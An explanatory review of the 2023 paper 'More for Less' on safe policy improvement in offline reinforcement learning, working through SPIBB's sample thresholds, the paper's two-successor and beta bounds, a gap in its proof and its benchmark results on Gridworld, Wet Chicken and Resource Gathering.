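# "More for Less": tighter guarantees for safe policy improvement (Wienhöft, Suilen, Simão and coauthors, 2023)

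## Improving a policy from recorded data without making it worse

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) is about safe policy improvement, which means learning a better way to act from a fixed set of recorded data, with a guarantee that the result is probably not much worse than the old way. To keep this guarantee, a learner may change how often it takes an action in a given situation, or state, only if the records contain enough examples of that action in that state. In earlier work, the required number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. The paper's main claim is that it need only grow with the logarithm of the number of states.

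Patrick Wienhöft of the Technische Universität Dresden and Marnix Suilen of Radboud University in Nijmegen share first authorship. According to the contribution statement published with the conference version, they contributed equally to developing and implementing the method, while Thiago D. Simão, Clemens Dubslaff, Christel Baier and Nils Jansen contributed to discussions, ideas and the presentation. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

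### A slippery grid

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the algorithm that *More for Less* analyses and tested it on a five-by-five grid, which can illustrate most of the concepts. An agent starts in the bottom left square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right square, and nothing otherwise. It can choose to go up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.10, and backwards with probability 0.05.

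This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP M has a finite set S of states (here 25 squares), a finite set A of actions (here four), and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state, and its performance ρ(π, M) is the average total discounted reward from the starting state. With γ = 0.95, the best policy on the grid has a performance of 0.6, roughly the discounted value of a reward of 1 received after ten steps.

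In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed set of past moves made by an existing policy, called the baseline, and has to propose a new policy without trying any moves of its own. On the grid, the baseline that Laroche and colleagues chose has a performance of 0.4. Laroche and colleagues have in mind settings such as crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome can take years to show and a bad update does harm in the meantime. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe a manager who already has a working strategy and will not replace it with an untested one without some assurance about how the two compare.

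### What "safe" promises

The assurance takes this form, where πnew is the new policy, πbase the baseline and M the true environment:

Pr( ρ(πnew, M) ≥ ρ(πbase, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most ζ. The user chooses both the admissible loss ζ and the failure probability δ. On the grid, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 would mean at least 90% confidence that the new policy scores 0.3 or more.

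Here, "safe" means "probably not much worse than the baseline", so a policy that scored 0.35 on the grid would qualify despite being worse than the baseline. Petrik and colleagues had used a stricter definition, under which a safe policy performs at least as well as the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) stress in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee compares the new policy with a baseline that is assumed to be safe. It therefore doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour. If the baseline drives a robot off a ledge one time in fifty, a new policy that does so equally often can still meet the guarantee.

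### Why the estimated model misleads

The obvious way to use the data is to build a model from them and compute the best policy for that model. The estimated model has the same states, actions and rewards as the real MDP, with observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities:

P̃(s′ | s, a) = #(s, a, s′) / #(s, a)

Here # counts occurrences in the data. The relevant unit is the state-action pair, which is one action taken in one state, and its successors are the states that can follow it. Suppose the data record 40 uses of "up" in some square, after which the agent moved up 29 times, left 5 times, right 4 times and down twice. The estimated probabilities are 0.725, 0.125, 0.10 and 0.05, and their absolute differences from the true probabilities add up to 0.05. This sum is the L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to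 2 when they have no outcome in common.

If the baseline chose "down" exactly once in the square just left of the goal and happened to slip sideways into the goal, the estimated model would have "down" reaching the goal with certainty. "Right" reaches it only about three times in four, so the best policy for the model goes down. On the real grid, that move leads away from the goal three times in four. The L1 distance at this state-action pair is 1.8. Optimisation tends to favour actions with such errors, because an action looks best when the data happen to exaggerate its value.

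Laroche and colleagues saw the effect in experiments that they repeated 100,000 times. Optimising on the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large data sets. They attribute this to actions the baseline rarely takes, because even a large data set may contain only one or two examples of them. The same method became safe at 100 recorded trajectories when they collected the data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, which supports their explanation.

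Petrik and colleagues proved that a policy optimised on the estimated model performs worse than the best possible policy by at most an amount proportional to the model's largest L1 error at any state-action pair. A single badly sampled pair can therefore make the bound useless, and they note that the policy may well be unsafe.

### Falling back on the baseline

Their remedy was to mix the two policies, using the new one where the model is accurate and the baseline where the model is inaccurate. Earlier methods had accepted or rejected a new policy as a whole. Unfortunately, finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, achieves a similar effect with a much simpler rule.

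The algorithm first counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. Pairs that occur fewer than N∧ times are called bootstrapped pairs, and the new policy must give their actions exactly the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value, which is the discounted reward that the estimated model predicts for taking the action and then following the current policy. Changing the policy changes these values, so the algorithm recomputes them and updates the policy again until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues proved that the final policy is the best, as measured on the estimated model, among all those that match the baseline at the bootstrapped pairs.

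Their appendix works through one update in a state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 |

Actions 2 and 3 have a combined baseline probability of 0.7, all of which goes to action 3. Action 4 has the highest estimate but gains no probability, because its estimate is based on too few records. Action 1 has the lowest estimate but keeps its probability of 0.1 for the same reason. The estimated average value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. A learner that relied entirely on the model would have put all the probability on action 4, for an estimated value of 4.

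Laroche and colleagues tried a variant that may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but never raise it, so it could drop action 1. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but they could not extend the safety guarantee to it.

If only one action in a state has enough data, the rule changes nothing there, because that action keeps its baseline probability. The threshold therefore determines how much of the policy the algorithm can change, and if it is too high, the algorithm returns the baseline.

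### Where the linear growth comes from

How high the threshold must be depends on how fast frequencies settle down to the true probabilities. The standard tool is an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and co-authors published in 2003, which Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, restate. If a state-action pair has k successors and the data hold n independent samples of it, the probability that the L1 distance between estimate and truth reaches ε is at most

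(2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2)

The factor in front comes from counting groups of successors. The L1 distance is twice the largest gap between any group's estimated and true probabilities. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate overshoots by ε/2 to exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^k groups, but the estimates for the empty group and the full group are always exact. Adding up the limits for the other 2^k − 2 groups gives the formula.

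The guarantee needs accurate estimates at up to |S||A| state-action pairs at once, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so each pair is allowed a failure probability of only δ/(|S||A|). Solving for n (and ignoring the −2) gives (2/ε²) · log(|S||A|2^k/δ) samples per pair. If the possible transitions are unknown, any state might follow any other, so k = |S|. The logarithm then turns 2^|S| into |S| · log 2, or about 0.69 times the number of states, which is why the number of samples per pair grows linearly with the number of states.

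The last step is to convert an error in probabilities into a loss of performance. Let Vmax be an upper limit on the size of the total discounted reward, so Vmax is 1 on the grid. Laroche and colleagues show that if the estimates are within ε at every pair that is not bootstrapped, then the performance of any policy the algorithm may choose differs between the estimated model and the real MDP by at most 2εVmax/(1−γ). Errors at the bootstrapped pairs don't affect this bound because the new policy copies the baseline there. The proof groups the copied behaviour into longer steps, which is valid only if the baseline produced the data.

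The guarantee compares two policies, so the error enters twice. Setting ζ = 4εVmax/(1−γ) and substituting gives the original SPIBB requirement, in which Laroche and colleagues, who also estimate the rewards, carry one more factor of 2 inside the logarithm:

N∧ = 32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

Halving the admissible loss ζ quadruples the required number of samples. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25 if Vmax stays the same. Requiring more confidence increases it much less, since cutting δ to a tenth adds only 2.3 to the logarithm.

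For the grid, with ζ and δ both at 0.1, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, of which 17.3 comes from 2^|S|. Their product is about 32 million samples for each pair, even though the board has only 25 squares and no move has more than four possible outcomes. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that practitioners set N∧ by hand instead.

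Some of this comes from looseness in the proof. The full bound on ζ also subtracts the improvement that the estimated model predicts. This is unknown before the algorithm runs, so the formula for N∧ sets it to zero. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that the 2 in 2εVmax/(1−γ) is unnecessary. Removing it would reduce N∧ to a quarter of its value.

The rule that follows from the earlier theorem of Petrik and colleagues is the same formula with 8 in place of SPIBB's 32. It also gives a stronger guarantee, that the new policy is within ζ of the best possible one. But it requires that many samples at every state-action pair in the MDP, so the guarantee doesn't apply if there is even one action that the baseline never takes. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the largest L1 error the bound had to allow for was 2, the maximum, so the bound guaranteed nothing. SPIBB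 needs four times as many samples, but only at the state-action pairs where it changes the policy.

Both rules have a term that is linear in |S|, and a sharper version of Weissman's inequality would not remove it. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) tightened the bound for distributions with many outcomes in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. But Qian and colleagues showed that when all k outcomes are equally likely and n is large, the L1 distance grows with the square root of k. Keeping it below a fixed ε therefore takes a number of samples proportional to k, whatever inequality one uses. To make the requirement logarithmic, one has to bound something other than that distance. Wienhöft and colleagues try to do this by rewriting each random step as a chain of two-way choices.

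## What the theory shows: two-way choices and two new bounds

Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to one of four states, s₁ to s₄, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A simulator could pick the next state in a single draw or through a sequence of two-way choices. Wienhöft and colleagues build the sequence into the MDP by adding auxiliary states. After a, the agent reaches either s₁ or an auxiliary state x₂, which stands for "one of the others". From x₂ it reaches either s₂ or a second auxiliary state x₃, and from x₃ it reaches either s₃ or s₄.

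| Current position | One outcome | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| s, after action a | s₁ with 0.4 | x₂ with 0.6 |
| x₂ | s₂ with 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 | x₃ with 1/2 |
| x₃ | s₃ with 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 | s₄ with 1/3 |

Each two-way probability is the original one divided by whatever probability is left at that point. Multiplying along the path recovers the original numbers: s₂ has probability 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3, s₃ has 0.6 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.2, and s₄ has 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1. (The paper's formula for the very last outcome contains a misprint and would give s₄ about 0.86 at x₃. The correct value is whatever s₃ leaves over, and the paper's own drawn example uses it.)

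A state-action pair with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states. The order of the successors doesn't matter, and a balanced tree would need the same number as a chain. Splitting every pair with three or more successors this way gives a two-successor MDP.

An auxiliary state has only one action, so there is no choice to make there. It also has no reward and no discounting. Every policy therefore has exactly the same performance in the two-successor MDP as in the original. If the usual γ = 0.95 applied at x₂ and x₃, a reward reached through s₄ would be worth almost 10% less than the same reward reached through s₁, only because s₄ comes later in the list.

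### The same change to the data

The learner doesn't know the true probabilities, so Wienhöft and colleagues transform the records in the same way. Suppose a was taken 100 times in s and led to s₁ 40 times, s₂ 30 times, s₃ 20 times and s₄ 10 times. Then x₂ gets 60 visits, and 30 of them continue to x₃. From x₃, 20 lead to s₃ and 10 to s₄. Each record of reaching s₃ from s thus becomes three records, one each for the moves from s to x₂, from x₂ to x₃ and from x₃ to s₃.

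The transformed data contain 190 transitions instead of 100, but they add no information. The estimates 40/100, 30/60 and 20/30 multiply to give the original frequencies, so every policy also performs the same in the estimated model. The pair (s, a) still has 100 samples.

So nobody has to carry out the transformation. For any given threshold, SPIBB counts the same samples, optimises on the same estimated model and returns the same policy. The two-successor MDP is used only to work out how high the threshold must be.

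### The two-successor bound

With two successors, the factor 2^|S| in SPIBB's logarithm shrinks to 2² = 4. In return, the MDP has more states. Each of the |S||A| state-action pairs adds at most |S| − 2 auxiliary states, which makes at most |S|²|A| states in total. Putting both changes into the old formula gives the two-successor bound:

N∧ = 32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

Doubling the number of states adds 1.4 to this logarithm, however large the MDP already is. On the five-by-five grid, the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 13.6.

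One could also stop at three or more outcomes per step, which would need fewer auxiliary states. With at most k outcomes, the logarithm depends on 2^k/(k−1). The numerator comes from Weissman's inequality and the denominator from the smaller number of auxiliary states. This ratio is 4 for k = 2 and k = 3, 5.3 for k = 4 and 8 for k = 5. The choice matters little for the two-successor bound itself, since going from k = 2 to k = 5 would add only 0.7 to the logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues choose k = 2 because it allows the beta bound below.

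The old formula still gives a lower threshold when 2^|S| is less than 4|S||A|. With four actions, this holds only for six or fewer states, and even with 100 actions, only for twelve or fewer.

A more important comparison is with a user who knows that no action has more than k successors. As Wienhöft and colleagues read the old formula, this user could put 2^k into it, and the transformation would then help only if 2^k exceeds 4|S||A|. On the grid, that would take at least nine successors, but no move has more than four. With k = 4, the old logarithm would be 10.4, lower than the new one. SPIBB's proof may not permit this substitution, and the gap described below also affects that question.

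### The beta bound

After the transformation, every random step has two possible outcomes, like tossing a coin with an unknown bias p. Weissman's inequality has to work for distributions with any number of outcomes, and Wienhöft and colleagues get a tighter bound by analysing the two-outcome case directly.

They start from a uniform prior, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before they see any data. After k₁ heads and k₂ tails, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. If 40 of 100 tosses are heads, p lies between about 0.31 and 0.50 with 95% probability.

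The guarantee has to cover all the coins at once, so each gets a failure probability of only δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²), half of it at each end of the interval. For a given number of tosses n, the interval is widest when heads and tails are equally frequent. Let q(n) be the value that p falls below with probability δ_T/2 in that case. By symmetry, the interval runs from q(n) to 1 − q(n), so its width is 1 − 2q(n). With two outcomes, the L1 distance is twice the error in p, so this width is also the largest L1 distance between the estimate in the middle and any p in the interval. It replaces the error from Weissman's inequality:

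ζ = 4Vmax/(1−γ) · (1 − 2q(N∧)) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

To get N∧, one again sets the estimated improvement to zero and finds the smallest value that brings ζ down to the desired level. There is no closed-form solution, but a binary search finds this value quickly.

The paper's theorem omits the 2 in front of q, but the summary table includes it. The table must be right, because q(n) approaches 1/2 as the data grow. Without the 2, the expression in brackets would never fall below 1/2, and no amount of data would give a useful guarantee. Engelen and colleagues, including Suilen, also use the version with the 2.

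The beta interval improves moderately on the two-successor bound. On the grid, for large n, its width is about 4.4/√n, compared with 5.2/√n from Weissman's inequality. Because the width is proportional to 1/√n, the beta interval needs a little over a quarter fewer samples to reach the same width.

The beta bound also gives a different kind of guarantee from Weissman's inequality. Weissman's inequality limits how often the estimates would be too far off if one collected many data sets from the same environment, whatever that environment is. The beta interval describes what someone with a particular prior should believe about p after seeing one data set. A user who needs a guarantee for every possible environment therefore can't assume the beta bound provides one. Laroche and colleagues also call SPIBB's guarantee Bayesian, but the inequality they use doesn't depend on a prior.

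If all distributions over four successors are equally plausible, the first two-way choice doesn't have a uniform prior, because s₁ is expected to get a quarter of the probability rather than half. Wienhöft and colleagues show that the width formula still works as an upper limit, since these priors act like additional tosses and only narrow the worst-case interval.

### A gap in the proof

Both bounds rely on SPIBB's proof, which handles bootstrapped pairs by merging steps. Suppose a well-sampled action leads to a state where the baseline mostly takes rarely sampled actions. The new policy copies the baseline's probabilities for those actions, so Laroche and colleagues combine the copied moves with the action before them into one long step, which ends when the policy next takes a well-sampled action. The proof then only needs to limit the error in where these long steps end.

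A long step can end in many states even if each move has only a few outcomes. SPIBB's factor of 2^|S| allows for this. Even when users know the possible moves, therefore, the proof justifies replacing the factor with 2^k on the grid only if there are no bootstrapped pairs.

In their proof, Wienhöft and colleagues treat the action in every auxiliary state as bootstrapped. This seems a natural choice because each of these states has only one action and visits become scarcer along the chain (x₃ has only 30 in the example). Folding then joins action a to the whole chain behind it, which restores the original step with its four possible outcomes, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and its original error. The proof nevertheless applies Weissman's inequality as if the step had two outcomes. The same problem arises at ordinary bootstrapped pairs, so it would remain even in an MDP that had two successors per pair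 from the start.

Treating the auxiliary states as ordinary, well-sampled states doesn't solve the problem, because their counts would also have to reach the threshold and their errors would add up along the chain. SPIBB's lemma also assumes that every step is discounted by at least γ, but steps out of auxiliary states are not.

An example shows that the gap exists. In the starting state, action a leads to each of 100,000 states with equal probability. In each of these states, the agent chooses between a final reward of +1 and one of −1. A second action in the starting state leads to the same 100,000 states, and the baseline takes this action so often that both choices in each of those states are well sampled. Let γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and Vmax = 1, and let N be both the number of samples of a and the threshold.

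For N well above 100,000, the L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions after a is about √(2 × 100,000/(πN)), or 252/√N. The proof allows for only 7.6/√N. One policy always uses a, then picks +1 in the states that a led to more often than expected and −1 in the others. All the sampling errors raise this policy's estimated performance, so the estimate exceeds the true performance by half the L1 distance (the half comes from γ), or about 126/√N.

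The proof applies SPIBB's lemma "for arbitrary bootstrapped policies", which would limit this difference to about 30/√N with probability at least 90%. With a million samples of a, the actual difference is about 0.125 and the claimed limit is 0.030. The claim fails for almost every data set of this size, because the L1 distance varies so little between them. SPIBB's own limit, about 1,490/√N, holds easily.

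This example doesn't refute the theorems, because they only compare the baseline with the policy that performs best in the estimated model, and the example uses neither. The baseline was fixed before the data were collected. The optimised policy picks +1 in all 100,000 states, so its estimated performance is exactly right regardless of which states action a reached more often. To produce the large error, a policy has to choose −1 in half the states, even though +1 is better.

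The printed argument doesn't prove the logarithmic bounds, though they may well be true, perhaps with different constants. Engelen and colleagues restated both bounds in 2025, citing the 2023 paper for the beta bound and describing that bound as the best known.

### Other ways to get a logarithm

A repair would have to avoid making a claim about all allowed policies at once. The usual method is to use a single value function, a list of how much each state is worth, chosen independently of the data. Estimating the average value after an action then requires only the mean of one bounded quantity. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in that estimate without counting groups of successor states, and covering all state-action pairs adds only log(|S||A|).

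*Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) used the optimal value function of the true environment in this way. It assumed that the learner can draw any number of samples from every state-action pair, and the number needed per pair grows only logarithmically with |S||A|. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model Is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) extended the range of accuracies for which such a result holds.

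These results make a logarithmic bound for SPIBB plausible, but they don't prove one. SPIBB's data cover some state-action pairs well and others hardly at all, and the data determine which policies it may choose. The best allowed policy, and therefore the natural value function to use, isn't fixed in advance.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) had already avoided the factor 2^|S| by using the baseline's value function, which is fixed in advance. Its algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, replaces the strict threshold with a budget ε for each state. To check a policy against the budget, the algorithm multiplies the size of the change in each action's probability by an error estimate for that action, then adds up the results. If the error is 0.5 for a rare action and 0.05 for a common one, a budget of 0.1 lets the policy shift about 0.18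 of probability from the common action to the rare one.

For the error, they use a limit on how far the estimated value of taking an action and then following the baseline can be from the true value. With n samples, this limit is Vmax·√((2/n)·log(2|S||A|/δ)). They prove that a policy within the budget loses at most εVmax/(1−γ) compared with the baseline if, in every state, its actions have at least as high an estimated value, on average, as the baseline's actions. These values all assume that the baseline is followed after the first action.

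A single round of policy improvement meets this condition, but further rounds may not, because they use the values of the changed policy instead of the baseline's. For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues give another theorem. It has a bound that again includes 2^|S|, and it also assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one.

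In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that this assumption often fails. If an action leads to n new states with equal probability, each gets about 1/n of the samples, so the errors at those states are about √n times as large. For a discount factor γ above 0.71, two such states are enough to violate the assumption. In randomly generated MDPs, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied it everywhere when γ was above 0.6. They concluded that the original Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe.

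Scholl and colleagues also corrected the theorem without 2^|S|. Hoeffding's inequality requires an average of independent observations, and values computed from the estimated model are not such an average. The corrected theorem instead uses the average of the total discounted rewards observed after each use of the action, and these totals must be independent of one another. They then built a version of the algorithm that enforces the condition on the chosen actions in every round, and this version does have a valid guarantee.

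Their corrected theorem also applies to a simplified SPIBB that performs one round of improvement using these averages. Such a policy changes only actions with at least N∧ samples, and in any state the changes in probability add up to at most 2. Inserting this into the theorem gives

N∧ = 8·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 2|S||A| / δ )

On the grid, this is about a seventh of what the two-successor bound requires, and it doesn't depend on the disputed step. But a single round can miss improvements that require changes in several states together. For example, if going left is better only when the policy also changes what it does afterwards, going left won't look better under the baseline's values.

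## What the calculations and benchmark runs show

Wienhöft and colleagues first compare the bounds on a hypothetical MDP with four actions, Vmax = 1 and γ = 0.95, where the user asks for ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. For different numbers of states, the formulas give these thresholds, in millions of samples per state-action pair:

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
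| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8,890 | 33 | 27 |

The original bound requires about 890,000 more samples per state-action pair for each additional state, while the two-successor bound requires 1.8 million more each time the number of states doubles. The gap therefore grows with the size of the MDP, and at 10,000 states the two-successor bound requires about 270 times fewer samples.

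For small MDPs, the saving is less than Wienhöft and colleagues report. They write that the original and two-successor bounds differ by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but the formulas give a factor of about 5 there, and the factor reaches 10 only near 250 states. With the beta bound, it reaches 10 at about 180 states.

### Why the numbers stay so large

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these amounts are infeasible in practice, since even an MDP with 100 states needs more than 10 million samples per pair. If a system recorded one decision per second, all for the same pair, collecting 16 million samples would take six months. Covering all 400 pairs would take about 200 years. SPIBB doesn't need enough samples of every pair, but it can only change the policy in a state where at least two actions have reached the threshold. If the baseline takes one of those actions 1% of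 the time, the data must contain 1.6 billion visits to that state.

The new bounds still require a very large number of samples because they only shrink the logarithm. At 100 states, the logarithm falls from 78 to 16, but the factor in front of it, 32·Vmax²/(ζ²(1−γ)²), is still 1.28 million. Even if a better proof reduced the logarithm to 1, the user would need more than a million samples per state-action pair.

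The factor is so large because the proof relies on very accurate estimates. To keep the loss below 0.1, it requires an L1 distance of at most ζ(1−γ)/(4Vmax) = 0.00125 at every pair that isn't bootstrapped. If a move succeeds with probability 0.75 and the data give an estimate of 0.7507, with the excess taken from one other outcome, the L1 distance is 0.0014, which is already too large. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so this precision takes hundreds of thousands of samples even for a single pair with two outcomes, and more if the estimate must hold with high confidence or at many pairs.

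Limiting SPIBB to a single round of improvement allows a valid guarantee with a smaller constant, which lowers the requirement to 2.9 million samples per pair at 100 states and 3.6 million at 1,000. This is much lower than the beta bound's requirement, but still hardly practical.

### Three benchmarks with thresholds set by hand

Since nobody can collect this much data, people who use SPIBB pick N∧ by hand, like any other hyperparameter. Engelen and colleagues still did so in 2025, with values of 200 and 1,000. In their experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues also pick a threshold for the original bound, run SPIBB with it, and compute the ζ that the bound gives. They then calculate the thresholds that the two new bounds need for the same ζ, and run SPIBB again with each.

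They do this on three benchmarks. Gridworld is the slippery five-by-five grid from Laroche and colleagues, with the same baseline. Wet Chicken, also with 25 states, is about a canoeist on a river who earns more the closer the boat gets to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over the edge. In Resource Gathering, which has 376 states here, an agent collects valuables on a grid and tries to bring them home without being attacked. There are three hand-set thresholds for each:

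| Benchmark | Original bound (set by hand) | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 / 200 / 400 | 55 / 110 / 219 | 27 / 67 / 146 |
| Wet Chicken | 60 / 120 / 180 | 34 / 67 / 101 | 10 / 36 / 61 |
| Resource Gathering | 600 / 800 / 1,000 | 43 / 57 / 71 | 12 / 25 / 37 |

The two-successor thresholds don't really depend on ζ, because both formulas have the same leading factor, which cancels and leaves the ratio of the two logarithms. In Gridworld the ratio is 13.6/24.9, or 0.55, so a hand-set threshold of 100 becomes 55 and one of 400 becomes 219, after rounding up. Resource Gathering has a much lower ratio, 0.07, because it has more states.

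The beta thresholds behave differently. Their advantage is larger at the small values in this table than at values large enough for a meaningful guarantee. In Gridworld, the beta bound needs 28% fewer samples than the two-successor bound for thresholds in the millions, but 51% fewer with a hand-set threshold of 100. In Resource Gathering, it improves on the original bound by a factor of 18 for large thresholds, but by a factor of 50 when the threshold falls from 600 to 12. The advantage grows because the bell-curve approximation, which is accurate for large samples, overstates the width of the beta interval for small ones. The uniform prior also counts as two extra tosses, which matters when there are only ten real ones.

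If ten samples of a state-action pair in Wet Chicken split evenly between two outcomes, the beta interval for each outcome's probability runs from about 4% to 96% at the required confidence. The beta version of SPIBB can still change the policy at that pair, because the hand-set threshold of 60 samples corresponds to an equally uninformative error under the original bound.

### Earlier improvement, and some bad runs

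For each data set size, Wienhöft and colleagues generated data and learned a policy 1,000 times. They report the mean performance and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean over a given percentage of runs with the worst performance. The 10% CVaR averages the worst 100 runs, while the 1% CVaR is rather noisy because it averages only the worst 10. By comparison, the 1% CVaR that Laroche and colleagues report for Gridworld averages 1,000 runs.

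In all three benchmarks, the versions with lower thresholds began to improve on the baseline and approached the optimal policy with less data. The beta version needed the least data. In Gridworld, it started to improve with about half as much data as the original version needed.

Wienhöft and colleagues observe that the data needed falls roughly in proportion to the threshold. This is expected, because a pair's count grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a threshold a quarter as high should take about a quarter of the data to reach. In Gridworld, however, the beta thresholds are 27% to 37% of the original ones, while the data needed fell only to about half. Some of the advantage may be lost because the policy changes are based on poorer estimates, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

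Simply optimising on the estimated model was unreliable. In each benchmark, this method's CVaR fell well below the baseline at several data set sizes, which agrees with Laroche and colleagues' earlier findings in Gridworld.

Resource Gathering is harder to interpret than the other two. According to the paper, the baseline follows the optimal policy except that it takes each non-optimal action with probability 0.00001. As described, this baseline is already almost optimal. With four actions and γ = 0.95, the deviations could lower its value by at most about 0.1% of Vmax, far too little for a visible improvement. A state would also need 1.2 million visits, on average, before a given non-optimal action had been taken 12 times, the lowest threshold. The paper reports improvement here too, so its description of the baseline may be incomplete or contain an error. Wienhöft and colleagues have archived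 their code, so others can check which baseline they used.

### An empty guarantee

The three versions differ only in N∧, so anyone could have obtained the same policies by setting it to 27 instead of 100. The lower value would be justified by having the same guarantee as the higher one, so it matters what that guarantee is.

In Gridworld with N∧ = 100, the original bound allows an L1 distance of 0.71 at each pair. The proof multiplies this by 4Vmax/(1−γ), or 80·Vmax, which gives a possible loss of about 56·Vmax. But total discounted rewards lie between −Vmax and Vmax, so no policy can lose more than 2·Vmax. Subtracting the estimated improvement, which can't exceed 2·Vmax either, still leaves the bound far above that limit. With N∧ = 400, the highest value in the Gridworld runs, the possible loss is still 28·Vmax. At the same discount factor, the lowest N∧ values for Wet Chicken and Resource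 Gathering give possible losses of 73·Vmax and 76·Vmax.

With the new thresholds of 55 and 27, the guarantee is still that the policy will lose no more than 56·Vmax. Every policy satisfies this, however badly it performs.

How many samples would it take for the guarantee to exclude anything at all? Ignoring the estimated improvement, the bound on the loss in Gridworld falls below 2·Vmax at these thresholds:

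| Bound | Loss below 2·Vmax | Loss below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 80,000 | 2.0 million |
| Two-successor | 43,000 | 1.1 million |
| Beta | 31,000 | 0.8 million |

The last column is more relevant to this benchmark. Rewards in Gridworld are never negative and the baseline scores 0.4, so no policy can lose more than 0.4. The beta bound does not fall below this maximum loss until each pair that SPIBB may change has about 800,000 samples, 30,000 times the lowest beta threshold in the experiments.

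The runs therefore can't confirm or refute the guarantee, and they give no information about the gap in its proof. A test would need a ζ smaller than the largest possible loss, and would count how many runs fell short of the baseline by more than ζ. CVaR doesn't quite measure this. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows a loss larger than ζ on one data set in ten, so the 1% CVaR could be very poor even if the guarantee held.

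The runs are evidence that lower thresholds work better than higher ones on these three tasks, at least within the range Wienhöft and colleagues tried. The runs don't show how low the threshold can go before this stops being true, because they computed the lower thresholds from the hand-set ones and didn't keep lowering them until SPIBB became unsafe.

Other provably safe algorithms have the same problem. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, checked the guarantees of several and concluded that they need huge amounts of data to be useful. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss they observed was within the allowed loss, ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in one of their benchmarks.

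### What happens when the threshold changes

Laroche and colleagues had already varied the threshold N∧ systematically in 2019, measuring the 1% CVaR in Gridworld for many combinations of threshold and data size, from 10 trajectories to 10,000. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except for a slight loss with low thresholds on data sets of 10 trajectories. Higher thresholds made the algorithm more cautious, so it needed more data to improve.

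With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe in these runs and still came close to the optimal policy on large data sets. Wienhöft and colleagues used the same grid and baseline, and all nine of their Gridworld thresholds are higher than 20, so it was already known that SPIBB could do well there with a threshold like 27. When ζ and δ are 0.1, the beta bound requires 12 million samples, about 600,000 times the threshold of 20. The bound has to cover every environment, and a threshold that works in one environment with one baseline may not work in others, but the size of the difference suggests that the bound is very loose for this grid.

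The safe range depends on how the data were collected and how good the baseline is. When Laroche and colleagues collected data with a policy that acts at random instead of with the baseline, SPIBB was no longer completely safe for thresholds up to 10 and data sets of up to 20 trajectories. They also generated random MDPs with baselines of different quality and found that a bad baseline was easy to improve safely, even by optimising on the estimated model. With a very good baseline, the variant of SPIBB that may lower the probability of rare actions was slightly unsafe at low thresholds but safe at higher ones.

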